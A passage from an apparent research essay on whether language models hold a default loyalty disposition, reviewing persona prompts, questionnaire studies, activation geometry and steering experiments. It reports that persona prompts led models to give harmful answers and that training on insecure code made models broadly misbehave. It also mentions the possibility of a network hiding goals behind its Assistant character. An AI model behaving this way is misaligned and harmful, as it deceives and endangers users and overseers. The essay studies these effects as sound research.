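Other recent experiments each have some of the parts needed to test this. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) uses a whistleblowing story about a doctor who bills for treatment that never took place, but its personas vary in age, gender and student status, not politics. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), an agent weighs the truth against agreement with a peer whose persona resembles its own, but the study defines groups by persona similarity rather than political labels.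 *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) includes an official who awards a contract to a friend's company over a slightly better bid, but it compares languages instead of personas. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to put plain liberal and conservative personas in a conflict like these and also measure their loyalty scores.

### What a direct test would need

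Such a test could use the whistleblower scenarios with "You" as the witness and "your friend" as the culprit. Reports of friends alone wouldn't be enough, because a persona might let everyone off. The stranger provides the comparison:

loyalty effect = percentage of strangers reported − percentage of friends reported

Suppose a liberal persona reports 90% of strangers and 70% of friends, and a conservative persona reports 75% and 55%. The conservative persona protects more friends because it is more lenient overall, but the loyalty effect, the gap between the two rates, is 20 points for both. A test of this effect would have to use fairly minor offences, since a model that reports everyone has no loyalty effect to measure.

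The loyalty score should come from a separate conversation, so that the model can't match its choices to ratings it has just given. The test would also need many different personas with each label, because the label alone could produce a strong overall correlation between score and choice. This would happen if, for example, every conservative scored 3.5 and protected friends more, while every liberal scored 2.5 and protected them less. The score is a useful predictor only if, among personas with the same label, those who score higher also show a larger loyalty effect.

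Good scenarios are hard to write, even with sensible instructions like those in *PersonaManifold* (2026): describe a concrete everyday situation, offer actions instead of levels of agreement, never name a moral foundation, and avoid questions with a socially correct answer. One of the paper's example questions is about a neighbour's teenage son playing loud music at night, and putting in earplugs because he is young counts as "Loyalty/tolerance". That would measure patience more than loyalty. People who don't know the intended answers should check which option they see as the loyal one.

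The groups should vary too, from a church or an army unit to a trade union or an environmental campaign, so that they aren't all ones that one side already likes. Real liberals and conservatives should face the same choices and fill in the same questionnaire, because without them we wouldn't know how strongly a loyalty score should predict choices.

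## Does moral mimicry show that a model has no loyalty disposition of its own?

Moral mimicry doesn't show that a model has no loyalty disposition of its own. If a model's loyalty score changes with the political label in the prompt, the model can answer in character, which it could do with or without such a disposition. To rule one out, we would also have to assume that a model given no label is just playing another role. Measurements inside three open models count against that assumption for chatbots, though they didn't cover loyalty. A separate study found an internal representation of loyalty in 14 models, which suggests that they can use the concept but doesn't show how much weight they give it.

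### What a default disposition is

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under stated conditions. Glass is fragile because it tends to break when dropped. Wrapping it in foam masks that tendency by preventing the break, but the glass is still just as fragile.

A model's default disposition is its tendency when the prompt assigns no role. For loyalty, this includes how the model rates loyalty items, how harshly it judges betrayal, and what it chooses when loyalty conflicts with something else. The default score measures only the ratings. A role prompt might mask the disposition without changing it, while further training can change it.

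Because models choose words by probability, we can write the tendency for a single questionnaire item as:

P(rating | item, no role)

Every model assigns some probabilities to the possible answers to a loyalty question, so every model has a default disposition in a minimal sense. But people who ask whether a model has a loyalty disposition of its own presumably mean a tendency that persists across ordinary changes of wording, language and format, and that appears in judgments and choices as well as ratings. A model that rates an item 4 in one wording and 1 in a close paraphrase hardly has a view about loyalty, even though it has probabilities for each wording.

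### The missing premise

The argument from mimicry is that the loyalty score depends on the role, since it is lower with a liberal label and higher with a conservative one, and that the model therefore has no loyalty disposition without a role.

Moral mimicry doesn't show that a model has no loyalty disposition of its own. The volunteers in the 2012 stereotype study gave different loyalty ratings when they answered as a typical liberal or a typical conservative, and they still had ratings of their own.

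Models show a similar pattern on a different subject. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, gave three open models harmful questions together with personas likely to answer them, such as an extremist. Depending on the model, 65% to 89% of the responses were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the personas. The responses depended heavily on the role, but the models clearly had a default tendency to avoid harmful answers.

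We can also put the problem in terms of evidence. How far a shift in the score should move us towards "no default disposition" depends on how much more likely the shift is if that is true:

new odds = old odds × P(shift | no default) ÷ P(shift | default)

Any model that is good at following instructions will shift its loyalty score when prompted with a political identity, whatever its score is without the prompt. Suppose the score would shift in 99% of models with no default disposition and in 90% of models with one. Observing a shift would then multiply the odds that a model has no default by only 1.1, which raises a 50% probability to about 52%.

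Simmons's main experiment, which gave moral mimicry its name, also can't show whether a model has a loyalty disposition of its own, because every prompt included a political identity. We can't infer from a model's ability to mimic a group how it behaves when it isn't mimicking one.

The argument also depends on the premise that an unlabelled prompt is only one more role. It is plausible that the assistant a user talks to is a kind of character. But the argument requires the stronger claim that this character has no special standing, so that its loyalty score is no more the model's own than the score of a football fan or a cult lieutenant the model is asked to play. If training has made the assistant the model's usual character, the model does have a default disposition, and the character explains where it comes from.

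### Three views of the unlabelled prompt

On the *simulator view*, a language model can produce many characters and has no values apart from theirs. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists several earlier writers who discussed models as simulators of characters, including the pseudonymous janus in 2022 and Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. In one of its examples, the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent what David wants and what he owes a friend, but it would be odd to call the model disloyal because David is.

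Simmons's framing is close to this view but more cautious, since he neither claims nor denies that a model means its moral arguments.

On the *assistant-character view*, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, defend a version of this view. They expect training on a response to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. On this view, a model can have a default loyalty score even if its developer never trained it on loyalty items. Training on thousands of helpful, even-handed replies makes some kinds of character more likely than others, and the model rates loyalty as a character of those kinds would.

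Some of their evidence comes from experiments that change what a training example implies about the Assistant. Training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave in general, but not if the user's request in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases. They think the results differ because writing bad code on request isn't a sign of bad character. In another experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German.

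The Assistant also seems to borrow from human characters. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". This borrowing might explain why a model will sometimes rate its pride in its country's history, although it has no country. But the assistant-character view doesn't explain every change in a default loyalty score. After training on insecure code, DeepSeek gave every loyalty item the highest rating, and a malicious character would have no obvious reason to do that.

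Marks and colleagues accept much of the simulator view. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs or values to the network, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, much as we do to David. So whether "the model" has a loyalty disposition of its own depends partly on whether the term means the network or the Assistant. The network, which can produce any of the characters, may have no such disposition even when the Assistant people use has a steady one.

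*The persona selection model* also leaves open whether the network has goals beyond those of its characters. It discusses two opposite possibilities, that the network is like an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons, or that it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. A loyalty questionnaire could hardly distinguish between these, because the Assistant would fill it in either way. It is also uncertain how heavier training will change the Assistant. A reader commenting on the piece on the forum LessWrong contrasts it with the scenario AI 2027, in which large amounts of reinforcement learning distort the existing persona.

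According to the *questionnaire critique*, surveys designed for people can't reveal dispositions in models because the answers depend too much on wording and context. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* denies that models possess ideologies in a human sense, citing a 2024 paper by Paul Röttger and colleagues among others. It treats a model's political scores as tendencies in what the model represents, not as beliefs. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites work by Suhaib Abdurahman and colleagues, who found that models' answers vary too little and don't relate to other measures the way people's answers do.

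*Moral Lenses* also lists ways a survey could mislead. Training on human ratings may encourage answers that look good. A model might also give an answer that is merely good enough, as people do when they rush through a survey. However, a model that gives agreeable answers whenever it has no role still has a default disposition, though not one about loyalty.

The questionnaire critique is compatible with either of the other views. A model could have a steady tendency to protect a friend that the MFQ fails to detect, or it could have a steady MFQ score without having any such tendency.

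### What each view predicts

None of these sources sets out predictions for loyalty, but the following seem to be fair readings of each view.

| View | Default loyalty scores | Persona shifts | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator view | Depend on which speaker the context suggests, so small cues can change them | Large, and in line with what the training text associates with the role | Follow the role, with no tendency common to all roles |
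| Assistant-character view | Fairly steady across neutral prompts, and changed mainly by further training | Also large, but perhaps with some pull back towards the default | Without a role, fit the Assistant's ratings about as well as people's choices fit theirs |
| Questionnaire critique | Change with wording, answer options and language | Partly a response to cues in the prompt | Poorly predicted by the scores |

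All three views predict persona shifts, so moral mimicry isn't evidence for one over the others, and more label experiments of the same kind wouldn't help much. Default scores and choices are more informative, but the existing results are mixed. The changes with language and answer format fit the questionnaire critique. But models from several companies rated disloyal acts as less wrong than people did, as the assistant-character view would predict if their developers train for similar traits.

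The most useful finding from persona experiments would be a pull towards the model's default, because the simulator view gives no reason to expect one. For example, a model playing a conservative might score lower on loyalty than it predicts a conservative would. *Moral Lenses* comes close to testing this, but it assigns the model moral values and measures its political views.

### From loyalty to politics

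The researchers gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, a moral value to endorse or reject. The models then answered the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 propositions that places people on two axes, one from economic left to right and the other from socially libertarian to authoritarian. Each axis runs from −10 to 10. For loyalty, the prompt contained the six MFQ loyalty items, with answers that agreed with all of them or disagreed with all of them. The effect of loyalty is the difference between the two versions:

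shift = political score when endorsing loyalty − political score when rejecting it

The prompts presented these answers as the model's own, as those of another person whose politics it had to predict, or as those of a voter it had to win over as a political strategist. A fourth version dropped the questionnaire and described the model as a person who strongly endorses or rejects loyalty.

| Whose loyalty | Economic shift | Social shift | Models that crossed the midpoint of the social axis |
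|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, from questionnaire answers | +1.81 | +5.36 | 4 of 12 |
| Another person's | +1.80 | +6.64 | 8 of 12 |
| A voter's | +1.91 | +8.34 | 10 of 12 |
| The model's own, from a short description | +1.02 | +8.61 | 8 of 12 |

Endorsing loyalty made the models' answers much more socially authoritarian and slightly more right-wing on economics. With the short description, all 12 models moved in the authoritarian direction. So the models connect loyalty with conservative politics whether they start from loyalty or from a political label. Part of the shift may come from overlap between the tests, since the political test also has propositions about supporting one's country and taking pride in it. But there are too few of these to account for most of a shift of 5 to 9 points.

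The model's politics moved about a fifth less when the answers were supposed to be its own than when it was predicting somebody else's (5.36 versus 6.64), which could be a sign of a default. GPT-4o also rated the short reasons the models gave, from 1 to 5, for how well they followed from the assigned value. For loyalty, the average was 3.54 when the model spoke for itself, 3.99 when it predicted another person's answers and 4.12 when it played the strategist. The researchers suggest that biases from the model's own values may affect the first-person version.

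The short description makes this explanation less convincing. It also presents the value as the model's own, yet it produced the largest social shift. If the model's values limited the shift in the first person, they should have limited it here too. Perhaps they did, and the word "strongly" overcame them. A simpler possibility is that six questionnaire answers are a weaker instruction than a direct description. A fair comparison would use the same strong description for the model and for the other person.

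The researchers conclude that a model's political behaviour is not a fixed latent attribute, but emerges from moral cues and roles. This is true if "fixed" means that no prompt can change it, but a model can have a default disposition that prompts override. They also tested the models with no assigned values, and their chart for utilitarianism shows most of them starting on the economic left and the libertarian side. These starting points are default political positions, whatever their cause. They aren't loyalty scores, though, because a model could reach the same position through its answers about taxes and drugs.

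### Is the Assistant just another role?

Lu and colleagues tested the missing premise more directly by looking at where a model's default character lies among other characters inside the model. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and hive. Each role had five different prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. The models also answered the questions as themselves, either with no instruction or with one such as "Respond as yourself".

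While a model writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues averaged these over the responses for each role, so every role became a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most.

The main line was very similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and wanderers at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default was near the professional end, 3% of the way in from the edge of the range. On each of the next nine lines it was closer to the middle, at least 27% of the way in from either edge. The researchers found these lines using the roles alone and located the default afterwards, so the method didn't guarantee this result.

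This is decent evidence against the claim that an unlabelled prompt is just another role, because an arbitrary role would be unlikely to sit at the very end of the line that best separates the others. But the result also depends on the list of roles, which the researchers developed with Claude Sonnet 4 and which contains many fantastical creatures. With a list of shopkeepers, nurses and football fans, that line might be different, and the default might be somewhere in the middle of it.

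The default is also close to other characters, such as the generalist and the interpreter, and the same main axes appeared in the pretrained version of Gemma, before any assistant training. When Lu and colleagues pushed two pretrained models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. This fits the assistant-character view well, because training seems to have made a region that already existed the usual one.

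The models sometimes leave that region. In conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the default while helping with code or writing. They drifted away, without being assigned a role, when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

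For loyalty, this means that "no role" covers more than one condition. A model's default score might be different on a questionnaire given in a fresh conversation than on the same questionnaire given after an hour of talk about a family falling out. If the model has a stable disposition, its loyalty score should be roughly the same in both. Studies that start every item in a new conversation can't test this.

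Lu and colleagues didn't measure loyalty. In Qwen and Llama, the second most important line runs loosely from collective to individual, and the default is somewhere between the two ends. A model's position on this line tells us little about how it would weigh a friend against a rule, because the collective end consists of characters such as swarms and hives, which have no individual members who could betray them.

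The researchers could use their method to test loyalty by gradually pushing a model away from the Assistant end, with no role in the prompt, and giving it the MFQ at each step. If loyalty changed while most other scores stayed put, the default loyalty score would be specific to the Assistant. They could also add a conservative label and use activation capping, which stops the model's activations from moving too far from the Assistant. In their own tests, this cut harmful responses to persona prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on other tasks. If capping moved a conservative persona's loyalty score back towards the default, that would support the idea that the label had been masking a disposition. But capping might also just make the model worse at playing roles, so the test should include personas whose loyalty score is already close to the default.

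### Finding loyalty inside a model

*Tracing* looked for loyalty itself in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, testing a pretrained version and an assistant version of each. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to expand the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation. Another set of similar size described breaches of social convention that aren't moral violations.

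For each layer of a model, they calculated:

loyalty vector = average activations for loyalty scenarios − average activations for convention scenarios

The result is a direction in activation space. If it represents loyalty, other texts about loyalty should lie further along it than texts that aren't about morality. The researchers checked this with Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation.

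Loyalty passed the test in every pretrained model, but it had the weakest separation of the five foundations, typically 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for authority. A random loyalty post was further along the vector than a random comparison post about 56 times in 100, when chance would give 50. The researchers used whichever layer separated the posts best, so these figures are somewhat higher than they would be on new posts.

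The loyalty vector may capture more than loyalty. The loyalty scenarios were more positive in tone than the convention scenarios and nearly three words longer on average. A more serious problem is that the models barely distinguished loyalty from authority, with a separation between 0.06 and 0.27 in all 14 models. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, the separation was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between authority and purity. A vector meant to raise loyalty could be raising something more general, such as compliance with what others expect.

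This arrangement doesn't match the division into individualizing and binding foundations either. Purity was separate from the other four in 12 of the 14 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. The researchers think training that rewards compliance may have drawn fairness, loyalty and authority together, and they don't treat the result as a test of how human morality works.

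All five vectors were already present in the pretrained models. Assistant training changed them differently in each model family. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers before assistant training and 4% afterwards. In Qwen2.5 7B, the training made every foundation harder to separate. So assistant training seems to modify an existing representation of loyalty instead of creating one.

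### Pushing the loyalty score up and down

The researchers then added each vector to a model's activations while it answered the MFQ-2, a technique known as steering. The strength of the push, ρ, ran from −0.2 to 0.2, where 0.2 means a push one-fifth as large as the layer's usual activations. For small pushes, the score followed a nearly straight line:

*S*(ρ) ≈ *S*(0) + *k*ρ

Here *S*(0) is the score with no push, and *k* is how sensitive the score is to the vector. The loyalty score rose with positive pushes and fell with negative ones in all 14 models. Pushing failed in only two of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, which were care and authority in the assistant version of Qwen3. In the 11 models checked, scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.25 percentage points.

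Steering shows more than the Reddit test because it changes the model's answers instead of only finding a pattern that accompanies them. But steering had a fairly weak effect on loyalty in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, the one model the researchers describe in detail. A push of the same size moved its loyalty score about a third as far as its care score.

The researchers also made success easier by trying every layer and keeping the one with the steepest reliable rise. A small push in almost any direction can change a score roughly linearly, so with dozens of layers to choose from, a few are likely to show a rise. Running the same search with random vectors would show how many of the 68 successes to expect by chance. Measuring the loyalty vector's effect on the other scores would also help. If it raises purity and care just as much, it may be making the model agree with everything.

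This concern has some support. The researchers used networks called sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into thousands of narrower features, then had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that activated each feature most. GPT-5.1 found features for physical suffering, government and religious education, but none that it could confidently assign to loyalty. The researchers attributed this to their limited sample of 50,000 documents, and they may be right. Even so, steering the model with the ten features most closely aligned with the loyalty vector raised loyalty scores, in some cases more than steering with the vector itself. Something other than a recognizable idea of loyalty may be responsible for part of that increase.

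They also tested whether steering changes a model's stated politics. They used a vector running from authority to care, so the result doesn't concern loyalty directly. Steering towards care should make a model rate itself as more liberal on a scale of 1 to 7, but only 4 of the 14 models did so. They attribute this to the noise in a single question and to assistant training that discourages models from taking political positions. But four of the seven pretrained models also moved in the wrong direction, even though they had no such training. The link between morality and politics was clearer when *Moral Lenses* described the moral values in words.

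### Having the concept and favouring it

None of this shows that a model favours loyalty. A model needs some way of representing what loyalty requires whether it is playing a convincing conservative, playing someone who despises loyalty, or writing a story in which David lets Linda down. Good mimicry would therefore need the internal moral structure that *Tracing* presents as an alternative to superficial mimicry. Pretrained models already have this structure, which is consistent with the simulator view.

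The way the researchers built the vector supports the same conclusion. The original vignettes describe violations, so a loyalty vignette is typically about a betrayal. The vector therefore marks that a text is about loyalty, whether or not the people in it are loyal. The researchers similarly say that their vectors encode the presence of a foundation and don't show whether a model expresses more binding values overall.

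The steering results leave out the default score because the researchers subtract *S*(0) before they calculate *k*. Suppose two models both have *k* = 2, with default loyalty scores of 1.8 and 4.0 on the MFQ-2. A push of 0.2 raises both scores by 0.4, to 2.2 and 4.4. The models are equally sensitive to the loyalty vector, even though one has a low default score and the other a high one.

To test whether a model's representation of loyalty contributes to a default disposition, researchers would have to remove the representation instead of adding to it. They could ask an assistant with no assigned role to choose between covering for a friend and telling the truth, then subtract the loyalty component from its activations and ask again. If it covered for the friend less often but its answers about strangers stayed the same, the representation had been making it favour the friend. If nothing changed,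 the model might still identify the situation as one about loyalty without that affecting its decision.
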